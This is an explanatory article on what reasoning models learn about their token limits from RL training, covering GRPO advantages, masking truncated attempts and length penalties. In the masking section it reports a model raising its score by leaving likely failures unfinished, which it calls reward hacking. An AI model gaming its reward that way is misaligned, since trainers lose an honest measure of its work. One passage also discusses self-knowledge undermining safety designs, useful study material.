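# What reasoning models learn about their own computational limits from truncation and token budgets

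## How reasoning models are trained and where token limits apply

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. Every attempt takes computing time, so developers stop any attempt that reaches a fixed number of tokens, even if it is unfinished. Some also lower the reward for long attempts.

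It is unclear what a model learns about its own computational limits from this. It might learn to write less overall, or to write little on easy problems and a lot on hard ones. Or it might learn to estimate how much work a problem will take and whether that work will fit within its token limit. The first two can happen without the third, and a falling average response length is compatible with all three.

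### Tokens, chains of thought and checked answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of Llama-3, a family of models from Meta, as 128,000 tokens. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program then draws one token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length.

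In most reinforcement learning, such as with robots or board games, the environment determines when an episode ends. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model's own token probabilities determine how long its response is. Training can therefore change response length as it can any other part of the model's behaviour.

The intermediate reasoning is called chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its prompt template specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The tag that closes the reasoning is the end-of-thinking marker, which the model has to produce itself, predicting it as it predicts any other text. A response therefore has two stopping points, the end of the thinking and the end of the whole response. An attempt that hits its token limit while still thinking will usually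 contain no answer to check.

Chains of thought vary widely in length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared public datasets of reasoning text produced by DeepSeek-R1 and found that examples above 20,000 tokens were rare. Some datasets skewed short, while others had long tails. The survey attributes the long tails to a larger share of complex problems, which typically produce longer chains. This explanation is inferred from the length distributions, not from a controlled comparison, but if it is correct, a single token limit mostly affects hard problems.

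The reward comes from a program. For mathematics, DeepSeek's researchers required the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that used the tags properly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) classifies such methods as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

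Neither of those rewards depends on length. The discount factor, a multiplier that can make later rewards worth less than earlier ones, usually doesn't penalize length either, because nearly all training frameworks for language models set it to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. With a factor of 1, a correct answer after 30,000 tokens receives the same reward as one after 300. Any pressure towards brevity has to come from somewhere else, such as the token limit.

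### One training step

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to reduce the computing resources needed for training. The earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well a partial response is going. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's attempts at the same problem with one another.

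Take one problem. The current model writes a group of attempts at it: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The checker scores each attempt, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which is the score's distance from the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

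Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of 16 are right, each wrong attempt gets about −1.73. The rarer outcome therefore carries more weight per attempt. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing useful to the update, as Wang and colleagues note.

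What remains is to change the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its token probabilities. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable where they stood, and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the adjustment small it computes, for each token, the ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the old one, and maximizes

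$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Once a probability has moved by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase the training objective. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. When training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

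GRPO in this form gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it does not single out where a failed attempt went wrong. Correct early steps lose probability along with the mistake that followed them. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token counts for less in a long attempt than in a short one. Wang and colleagues list later variants that divide by the total length of the group or omit the division.

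DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, and each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts per problem. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

The outcome of an attempt affects the model only through a small change in its weights, and the model never receives its score as input. A model can therefore adapt to a rule that no text has ever stated to it.

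### Four limits on length

"Limit" can mean at least four things here. For each, it helps to ask whether its value appears in the text the model is working from and whether reaching it changes the model's weights.

| Limit | What it bounds | Can the model see it? | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Prompt and response together | Usually not | No |
| Token limit in training | One attempt | Usually not | Yes, if stopped attempts count in the update |
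| Stated budget | Whatever work the allowance covers | Yes | Not by itself |
| Stop imposed by software at inference | One response, or its thinking | Not before it happens | No |

Each model is built with a context window, which is the amount of text it can refer to while writing, including the response in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for the others. A single request to a model with the larger window can generate at most 128,000 tokens, so a long answer to a short question reaches that limit well before it fills the window. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive messages from Anthropic's software about their window. They get the total at the start and, after each call to an outside tool, an update such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining.

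Token limits in training have grown substantially. *DeepSeekMath* set the maximum at 1,024 tokens. A year later, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a limit of 32,768, which its developers raised to 65,536 at step 8,200. The prompt template describes the tags and poses the question, but contains neither number. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a significant jump in both response length and performance at that step. Some of the extra length can be explained without learning, since responses that the old limit would have cut off could now continue. There was also no parallel run that kept the old limit. Still, it looks very much as if the old limit had been holding the model back, even though it never appeared in the prompt.

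A stated budget, by contrast, is a number the model can see but can exceed. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory allowance for a whole task, with a running countdown in the text the model reads. In its worked example, a developer allows 100,000 tokens for a security audit of some code. The model spends 5,000 on thinking and a first tool call, leaving about 95,000. It then uses 2,800 to read the tool's output and 4,000 on further work, leaving 88,200. A last round of tool output and a final report bring the countdown to 81,000. Setting a budget doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can also train a model to respect budgets, in which case the reward for doing so changes the weights.

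According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model rejects requests that set a fixed number of thinking tokens, and developers instead control the depth of its thinking by choosing an effort level, which is medium by default. Unlike a token budget, an effort level contains no token count that a model could use to pace itself.

During inference, when people use the finished model, the software around the model enforces the token limit. In Anthropic's API, the max_tokens parameter cuts the response off when it reaches the set number of tokens, even mid-sentence. AllThings.How, a technology site, describes this limit as invisible to the model, unlike the task budget. Software can also insert text that ends the thinking early and then let the model answer, a technique known as budget forcing. The model can read the inserted text, but only after its thinking has been stopped.

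The token limits used in training and at inference may well be the same number, and the same code could enforce both. The difference is that the training algorithm updates the model's weights after an attempt, while stopping a response at inference leaves them unchanged.

### Four quantities a model might know

Suppose a model is partway through an attempt and has written $t$ tokens. Four quantities are in play:

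- Tokens used so far is $t$ itself. The text already on the page fixes it, although nothing in the text need display a count.
- The limit, $L$, is the number of tokens at which something outside the model will stop the attempt.
- Remaining length is the number of tokens the response will still contain before it ends. If the last token turns out to be number $T$, the remaining length is $T - t$. Since the program draws each token at random, $T$ is not settled in advance, and a forecast can at best get the odds right.
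- Tokens needed is the smallest number of tokens with which this model solves this problem with some chosen probability, say one half. It depends on the model as much as on the problem. A single attempt does not reveal it; one has to run many attempts at different limits. For a problem that the model cannot solve at any length, no such number exists.

The word "remaining" can refer to the unused token allowance or to the output still to be written. Anthropic's countdown displays $L - t$, the unused allowance. When the model in the security audit finished its report, the countdown stood at 81,000, although the model had nothing left to write.

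Suppose a model is 6,000 tokens into a geometry problem, with a limit of 8,000. If nothing intervened, it would write another 1,000 tokens and stop at a wrong answer. It would need 20,000 tokens to solve the problem half the time. A countdown in the prompt would give the tokens used and the limit, but not the number the problem requires. The model's internal activity might indicate that the response is nearly over without indicating that the answer is out of reach at this length. Or the model might estimate fairly well that such problems take it 20,000 tokens, and still be cut off at 8,000 by a limit that no text had mentioned.

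These distinctions matter for some AI safety proposals, which would keep a problem-solver ignorant of itself and have separate modules decide how long it works. The hope is that a solver that doesn't know its own workings and limits would have less information to use if it ever pursued goals its designers did not intend. Training under token cutoffs may unintentionally undo this separation. If attempts score better when the solver anticipates running out of tokens, reinforcement learning will favour a solver that does this itself, even if the designers assigned the job to another module. How much harm this would do depends on what the weights come to encode. A habit of brevity would leave the design mostly intact, but an estimate of the tokens needed would be much harder to reconcile with it, because the estimate contains information about the solver as well as the problem.

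## What a cutoff tells the training algorithm

Under a token limit, the checker still gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, but an attempt has to reach its answer within the limit. An attempt that runs over gets 0 even if it was a few lines from the solution.

### One score for two kinds of failure

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, a competition problem. The first attempt gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. The second made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes one at a time when it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. A training run with that limit would score them 1, 0 and 0. The unfinished attempt would get the same score as the wrong one, although nobody knows how it would have ended.

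Let $\ell$ be the length an attempt would reach if nothing stopped it, and $L$ the limit. The average reward on a problem is the probability that an attempt is both correct and short enough, which is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{correct and } \ell \le L) = P(\ell \le L) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \ell \le L)$$

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this product and points out that training can raise either factor. Suppose 60% of attempts finish and half of those are right, for an average reward of 0.30. If 80% later finish but only 45% of those are right, the reward rises to 0.36 even though the finished answers are slightly less accurate. The team saw this pattern early in one of its own runs.

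### A group of eight attempts

Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight attempts at one problem, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt. Three finish with the right answer, two finish with a wrong one, and three hit the limit. One of the unfinished attempts would have reached the right answer at 9,000 tokens, and the other two would eventually have given a wrong answer.

If cutoffs count as failures, the scores are three 1s and five 0s, with an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each of the others gets about −0.77. Developers can instead mask the cutoffs by setting the advantages of unfinished attempts to zero. He and colleagues tried two versions, one that leaves those attempts out of the average and standard deviation and one that includes them.

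| Treatment of cutoffs | Right (3 attempts) | Wrong (2 attempts) | Hit the limit (3 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, average over the five that finished | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Masked, average over all eight | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| No limit | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 for the one that ends right, −1.00 for the other two |

The attempt that needed 9,000 tokens has an advantage of −0.77 with the limit and +1.00 without it. Training therefore makes its first 8,000 tokens less probable in the first case and more probable in the second. Nobody has checked the answers of three of the five attempts with negative advantages.

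The −0.77 also applies to the sound early steps of an unfinished attempt, so the update lowers the overall probability of whatever unfinished attempts contain more of than successful ones, which could be a slow method, repeated checking, or restating the problem. The limit of 8,000 affects the update only by determining which attempts score 1. If the limit were 9,000, the advantages in this group would be those in the last row.

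Masking removes the penalty for running over the limit, but training still favours attempts that finish, because only those contribute to the update. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a correct solution that needs 9,000 is not reinforced.

How strongly the update favours finished attempts depends on which attempts the algorithm averages over. When it averages over the five finished attempts, their advantages sum to zero, and the update moves probability from wrong finished answers to right ones without encouraging finishing in general. The update then targets only the second factor of the product, accuracy among finished attempts. A model could improve that factor by running over the limit on problems it would otherwise get wrong. When the algorithm averages over all eight attempts, the finished attempts' advantages sum to about +2.32, so the update makes finishing more likely on balance. In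 practice, masking tends to produce longer responses, as *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports for coding models and *Part I* (2025) reports for a 20,000-token limit.

Some groups give a clearer signal about length because their attempts differ only in whether they finished. Suppose five attempts are right, three hit the limit and none is wrong. If cutoffs count as failures, the right attempts get +0.77 and the others −1.29. If cutoffs are masked and scores are computed over only the finished attempts, all five scores are equal and the group contributes nothing. If all eight attempts hit the limit, as they do on problems the model never finishes in time, the group contributes nothing under any of these treatments. The model therefore learns most from cutoffs on problems it sometimes finishes in time.

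The original GRPO formula divides by length, so a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens pushes each of its tokens down four times as hard as an unfinished attempt of 8,000 does. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the resulting bias, which Liu and colleagues had identified. Training only on right attempts favours short responses, and training only on wrong ones favours long responses. A change in length during training may therefore come from this division rather than from the limit. The version by He and colleagues leaves out the division.

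### Right, wrong and unfinished as competing risks

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has a standard way to treat unfinished cases. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the statistician records that the patient survived at least that long. This is a censored observation. Jiang and colleagues treat an attempt that hits the limit in the same way, with tokens in place of time. A right ending and a wrong ending are competing risks, meaning that an attempt can have one or the other but not both. At any length $t$,

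$$F_1(t) + F_2(t) + S(t) = 1$$

where $F_1$ is the probability that an attempt has ended right by then, $F_2$ that it has ended wrong, and $S$ that it is still running. The training objective with limit $L$ is simply $F_1(L)$. Accuracy among finished attempts is $F_1(L)$ divided by $F_1(L) + F_2(L)$.

The two quantities can differ widely. Jiang and colleagues ran ten models on 1,387 test problems, ten attempts each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and the models' thinking modes switched off. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 13,870 attempts, 3,484 finished with a wrong answer and only 92 hit the limit. Of Qwen3.5-9B's, 285 finished with a wrong answer and 1,350 hit the limit. Almost 98% of its finished attempts were correct, but only 88% of all its attempts were. Training with that limit would probably teach the two models different things, because Qwen2.5-7B could gain reward almost only by getting more answers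 right, while Qwen3.5-9B could gain most of the available reward by finishing sooner.

Accuracy among finished attempts can also rise while overall success falls. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that 73.2% of complete reasoning texts on AIME 2024 ended in the right answer. Discarding texts longer than 12,000 tokens raised accuracy among the rest to 80.6%, but it removed 29.9% of the texts, so only about 56.5% of all texts were both right and short enough. With a 10,000-token limit, accuracy among the rest rose to 82.9%, but the share both right and short enough fell to about 51%. The figures also imply that more than half of the texts above 12,000 tokens ended in a right answer, which a training run with that limit would have scored as failures.

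This is a selection effect. Easy problems finish early, so the attempts still running are increasingly on hard problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate this effect from changes within an attempt. In six reasoning models, with budgets up to 16,384 tokens, they attribute the fall in accuracy to which attempts were still running. Those attempts kept or improved their answers. A fall in accuracy as thinking gets longer is therefore weak evidence that the extra thinking did harm.

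Researchers comparing models can bound how much unfinished attempts could change the result. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own right answers. The GRPO-trained models wrote more, and up to 10.3% of their attempts hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, against at most 3.3% for the fine-tuned models. Even when the researchers counted every unfinished GRPO attempt as wrong and every unfinished attempt by the fine-tuned models as right, GRPO led by 6.0 to 7.8 percentage points. On problems unlike the training set, 20 to 55% of GRPO attempts hit the limit, and the researchers drew no conclusion there. The training algorithm, however, has to give each unfinished attempt a score or leave it out.

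### Tokens below the limit cost nothing

A model could double the length of a response without losing reward, as long as the response still fit within its limit. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) states formally that, with a discount factor of 1, the expected reward equals the probability of a correct answer within the limit.

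Extra thinking can spoil a right answer, which would give the model a reason to stop early even without a length penalty, but the effect seems small. Zhou and colleagues examined 379 points at which a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had a correct answer. Letting it continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the loss came mostly from a few problems. A rule that always stopped at the best point would have raised this model's accuracy by at most 1.8 points and a 7B model's by at most 2.5.

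A fixed limit gives a model reason to learn whether an approach will fit, but not whether a problem needs 2,000 tokens or 6,000. Suppose a careful method is right 90% of the time when it finishes, but finishes within the limit only half the time, while a quick method always finishes and is right 60% of the time. The careful method succeeds in 45% of attempts and the quick one in 60%, so a model that could predict this would do better to use the quick method. With a higher limit of 16,000 tokens, the careful method might always fit and would then be the better choice. Estimating the tokens needed therefore helps only for problems near or beyond the limit, and a rough sense that an approach is too long would be enough.

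A charge for every token creates a different incentive. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, define the reward for stopping after $\ell$ tokens as

$$r = A - \lambda \ell$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is the charge per token. They interpret $\lambda$ as the gain in the probability of being right that would justify one more token. The best policy compares the value of answering now with the expected value of continuing and paying for it.

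If 6,000 more tokens would raise the probability of a right answer from 0.90 to 0.95 on problem A and from 0.10 to 0.60 on problem B, the gain per 1,000 tokens is about 0.008 on A and 0.083 on B. With any token penalty between those two values, the model should stop on A and continue on B. At 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, for example, the penalty for the extra work is 0.12, which is more than A's gain of 0.05 and less than B's gain of 0.50. Penalties of this size are realistic, since the nonzero ones that Ehab and colleagues tried range from 0.001 to 0.2 per 1,000 tokens.

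On these two problems a simpler rule, "stop once you are 90% sure", would give the same decisions. It fails on a third, problem C, where 6,000 more tokens would raise the probability of being right only from 0.10 to 0.12. Under the simple rule the model would continue, but at 0.02 per 1,000 tokens the penalty would be 0.12, six times the gain. The rule fails because current confidence doesn't determine how much further thinking would help. Ehab and colleagues prove that a fixed confidence threshold can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the probability of being right is known exactly.

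A discount factor slightly below 1 also penalizes length, but only when the answer is right. Ayoub and colleagues show that when the factor is close enough to 1, the best policy maximizes accuracy first and only then prefers shorter successes, while a stronger discount can favour a short policy that succeeds less often. With a factor of 0.99999, another 6,000 tokens reduce the reward for a right answer by about 6%, which is just enough to make stopping better on A and far too little to matter on B. On C the discount favours continuing, because a failed attempt earns 0 at any length. It therefore gives very little reason to give up on a hopeless problem, whereas a flat penalty per token does give one.

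To apply the marginal rule exactly, a model would have to predict how its probability of success grows with length. The number of tokens needed for a problem is only the point where that curve reaches the chosen probability, but the stopping decision depends on the curve beyond the current length. A per-token penalty rewards accurate predictions of the curve at every length, while a fixed limit rewards them only near the limit.

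### Agents that observe the time left

Whether a model can adapt to a limit also depends on what it can observe. Researchers encountered this problem in simulated robots and simple games well before reasoning models existed. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) compared agents that received the remaining time as an input with agents that did not.

In their simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every step in the trap gives −1. Since the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that observes the time left learns to do this. An agent that doesn't observe it can't tell the last moment from any other, so the best it can do is never jump.

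In another example, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 50%, and overtaking does so with probability 80% but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit in time. The agent that observed the time left learned when to risk overtaking, based on that time and its distance from the exit. The other agent could learn only a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

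A language model with no countdown in its prompt resembles the second kind of agent, except that the text so far determines how many tokens it has used. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never varies, an agent needs only the elapsed time, which it could measure for itself from the start of the episode. If the limit were 8,000 tokens throughout training, a language model could learn that number and would then have both numbers it needs to work out the time left. If developers later raised the limit, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model's knowledge would be out of date until further training corrected it.

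Knowing how many tokens remain would be most obviously useful near the limit. At 7,900 tokens out of 8,000, a model does better to guess than to leave its attempt unfinished, because the guess might be right. Pardo and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 300 steps. When the robot observed the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, though it would have fallen had the simulation continued. If a model reliably guessed just before its limit, that would show that it tracked tokens used against the limit, but not that it knew how many tokens the problem needed.

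Pardo and colleagues treat a limit differently when it exists only for the convenience of training, as is often the case with reasoning models. Developers may stop attempts at 8,000 tokens to save computing time and later let the finished model write 32,000. Pardo and colleagues' method does not count such a cutoff as a true ending. Instead, it adds to the score a learned estimate of how much reward the agent could still have collected from that position. With this method, a hopping robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million.

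GRPO can't readily do this because it dropped the second network that would supply the estimate. In the group of eight, an estimator that gave each unfinished attempt a one-in-three chance of success would have been right on average. Each unfinished attempt would then have scored 1/3, for an advantage of about −0.41 instead of the −0.77 it gets under the plain cutoff. Without an estimator, developers have to either count unfinished attempts as failures or leave them out.

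### Three things a model could learn

Several different changes in a model would raise its reward under a limit or a charge, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

The simplest thing a model could learn from a cutoff is to shorten all its reasoning. Suppose it writes 2,000 tokens on an easy problem, 7,000 on a moderate one and 12,000 on a hard one, with a limit of 8,000. If it learned to write 40% less on everything, all three would fit. It could do that by restating the problem less often or by checking each result once instead of three times, without distinguishing one problem from another. The clearest sign of this general shortening would be a similar percentage cut on problems that never came near the limit. Accuracy on hard problems should also fall if the model drops steps it needed.

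A model could also learn to match length to difficulty, using fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. This correlation is poor evidence that a model knows its own limits, even though it looks more like planning, because it could arise in other ways. A model that stops once it has found and checked an answer will write more on hard problems without forecasting anything. A model could also recognize types of problem from the wording of the question. For example, the statistical model of Jiang and colleagues forecasts when a language model's attempts will end, and whether they will be right, from the question's text and the language model's name, without access to the language model's internal workings.

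A self-estimate would be a forecast, stated by the model or encoded in its activations, of how many tokens it will use or need. To count as more than a by-product of stopping, the forecast has to exist well before the attempt ends, and it has to depend on both the model and the problem. If further training halves the tokens a model needs for geometry, its estimate for the same problems should fall too, whereas a judgement of how hard the problems are would not change. The model might also have such an estimate and not use it. To show that it does use it, researchers would have to change the estimate, or the limit the model expects, and see whether its choice of method or its stopping point changes as well.

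A fixed limit favours shorter responses in general, because cutoffs discourage long responses on every problem where some attempts finish in time, while an estimate of the tokens needed helps only near the limit. A per-token penalty does more to reward telling easy problems from hard ones, because saving a token raises the reward equally on both but usually reduces accuracy less on the easy ones. Under either scheme, a model could get most of the reward with habits and rules of thumb, so training would do little to favour a self-estimate unless it improved on them.

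## Training with a fixed token limit

In theory, a token limit favours shorter responses in general. The most useful tests of this start with a model that already writes long chains of thought and train it under a limit that many of its attempts exceed. Developers usually state these limits in thousands of tokens, so 8K means roughly 8,000.

### Counting cutoffs as failures

He and colleagues trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. The first stage of training limited each attempt to 8K tokens, and attempts that were cut off scored 0. At the start, about 40% of attempts hit the limit.

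Accuracy over all attempts rose from the beginning of training. For the first 100 steps, it rose mainly because far fewer attempts hit the token limit, while accuracy among finished attempts fell sharply. Finished attempts started to become more accurate only after about step 100.

The average may have fallen because the model hurried its reasoning, or because the attempts that newly fit within the limit were mostly on harder problems, which would lower the average even if no answer got worse. The two averages can't show which explanation is right, but in both cases the model first learned to finish within the limit.

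It is harder to tell from a single average how the model learned to finish. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report more detailed results in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. As a baseline for their own length reward, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model above, under limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. They tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, of which MATH500 is the easiest for the model and AIME 2024 the hardest. Each cell gives accuracy and average response length in tokens.

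| Training limit | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.9%; 5,042 | 71.6%; 8,202 | 43.3%; 11,510 | 28.9%; 15,956 |
| 8,192 | 81.8%; 1,795 | 70.9%; 2,560 | 43.9%; 2,841 | 24.8%; 4,465 |
| 6,144 | 80.9%; 1,351 | 66.2%; 1,917 | 42.1%; 1,947 | 20.2%; 2,821 |
| 4,096 | 77.7%; 1,054 | 62.2%; 1,484 | 38.5%; 1,564 | 19.2%; 2,481 |

The MATH500 results are the clearest evidence that the model shortened its work even where it already fit within the limit. Only 15% of MATH500 responses were originally longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with more than 75% on AIME. Yet average length fell by 64% on MATH500, to 1,795 tokens, less than a quarter of the limit, and by 72% on AIME. The few very long responses can't account for the MATH500 drop. Even if they had averaged 16,000 tokens, the other 85% would have averaged about 3,100, well above the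 new overall average.

The pattern is even more regular between the loosest limit and the strictest. Halving the limit from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens reduced average length by 41% on MATH500, 42% on AMC, 45% on OlympiadBench and 44% on AIME. General shortening would produce nearly equal percentage cuts like these on easy and hard problems.

Length still depends on the problem. In every row, the model writes least on MATH500 and most on AIME, and the order of the four sets stays the same. But this pattern existed before the limit applied, and training narrowed the gap. The model wrote 3.2 times as much on AIME as on MATH500 before training, and 2.5 times as much after training at 8,192 tokens. These results give no sign that cutoffs taught the model to match length to difficulty.

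The accuracy figures are also consistent with general shortening. Under the 4,096 limit, the model lost 6.2 percentage points on MATH500, about 7% of its original score, and 9.7 points on AIME, a third of its original score. It lost almost as many points on AMC as on AIME, but from a much higher starting score. The model seems to have dropped steps that were needed mainly on hard problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.1-point loss under the 8,192 limit is little more than one problem, but the losses grow as the limit gets stricter.

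The model shortened even responses that were never at risk of reaching the limit, although training did not penalize tokens below it. The likely reason is that the update discourages patterns common in unfinished attempts, such as repeated checking, and the model produces the same patterns on easy problems. The model had many unfinished attempts to learn from, since over 45% of responses hit the limit at the start of training and more than 10% still did after 200 steps.

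### A penalty that rises before the limit

Scoring cutoffs as failures makes a sharp distinction between a right answer after 7,990 tokens and one that would have arrived after 8,010. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, softens the edge with a penalty that rises over the last stretch before the limit. If $L$ is the limit, $c$ the length of that last stretch and $\ell$ the length of the attempt, the amount added to the score is

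$$p(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le L - c \\ \dfrac{(L - c) - \ell}{c} & \text{if } L - c < \ell \le L \\ -1 & \text{if } \ell > L \end{cases}$$

If the limit is 8,000 tokens and the penalty grows over the last 2,000, it is zero up to 6,000 tokens, −0.5 at 7,000 and −1 for any attempt that exceeds the limit.

Take a group of eight attempts, as before, with three right, two wrong and three unfinished. Let the right ones have 3,000, 5,000 and 7,500 tokens, and the wrong ones 4,000 and 7,000. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 before the penalty, the advantages are:

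| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens | 1 | +1.45 |
| Right, 7,500 tokens | 0.25 | +0.51 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, 7,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.43 |
| Unfinished (three attempts) | −1 | −1.05 |

The two short right answers get the same advantage, so below 6,000 tokens there is still no direct reward for brevity. Above 6,000, the model gets a graded signal that its answer is getting too long, which a plain cutoff does not provide. The model could learn to shorten all its answers, or to keep track of its length and start wrapping up at around 6,000 tokens. The second strategy would require some sense of where the limit is, but no estimate of how many tokens the problem needs.

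The wrong answer at 4,000 tokens gets a positive advantage because three unfinished attempts pull the average score below zero. In such a group, training encourages a quick wrong answer. But if wrong answers scored −1 instead of 0, that attempt's advantage would be about −0.18, still much higher than that of the unfinished attempts. Penalizing an attempt for running over, in addition to scoring it as a missing answer, therefore gives the model more reason to guess than a plain cutoff does.

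Penalizing unfinished attempts can also penalize sound reasoning. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DAPO team compared penalizing truncated attempts with masking them under a 16K limit, and that masking made training more stable and improved results. Not all later comparisons have agreed.

### Masking the cutoffs

He and colleagues tested both of their versions of masking in the 8K stage, alongside a run that scored cutoffs as failures.

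When the group average covered only finished attempts, their accuracy kept rising, as intended. But more and more attempts hit the limit, and accuracy over all attempts fell. The model gained by leaving likely failures unfinished. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the training.

The model seems to have separated attempts that would succeed from attempts that would fail, but greater reluctance to commit to an answer would explain this more simply than self-knowledge. A model that keeps working until it is confident will finish more often when it is right than when it is wrong, without forecasting how long anything will take.

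When unfinished attempts still counted towards the average, the results fell between those of the other two versions. On AIME 2024 with a 32K limit, which few responses hit, all three models were equally accurate, but the one trained without masking used fewer tokens. The team therefore dropped masking from its method.

Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained it by reinforcement learning with token limits that grew from stage to stage. They compared training with and without masking at each mathematics stage, starting both versions from the same model. Masking helped noticeably at 8K, where about 30% of attempts initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, training without masking gave better results, for example 71.4% against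 70.2% on AIME 2024.

*Part I* compares the two treatments on Qwen3-8B and on its base version, which has not had the later rounds of training. Masking helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. The masked models wrote longer responses than the unmasked ones at 20K. Masking went with shorter responses at 8K, but a limit of 8K shortens responses by itself, so some of that shortening may not be due to masking.

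| Comparison | Limit | Effect of masking on accuracy | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8K | None when tested at 32K | Longer |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 8K | Clear gain | |
| | 16K | Smaller gain | |
| | 24K | Almost none | |
| | 32K | Slight loss | Longer |
| *Part I* | 8K | Clear gain | Shorter |
| | 20K | Little gain | Longer |

The content of the unfinished attempts explains most of this pattern. *Part I* reports that under an 8K limit, many of them were long but sensible reasoning, while under a 20K limit, they were more often repetitive text that would never have ended. Penalizing a cutoff is wrong for the first kind and right for the second, so masking removes many misleading penalties at a strict limit but mostly removes appropriate ones at a generous limit.

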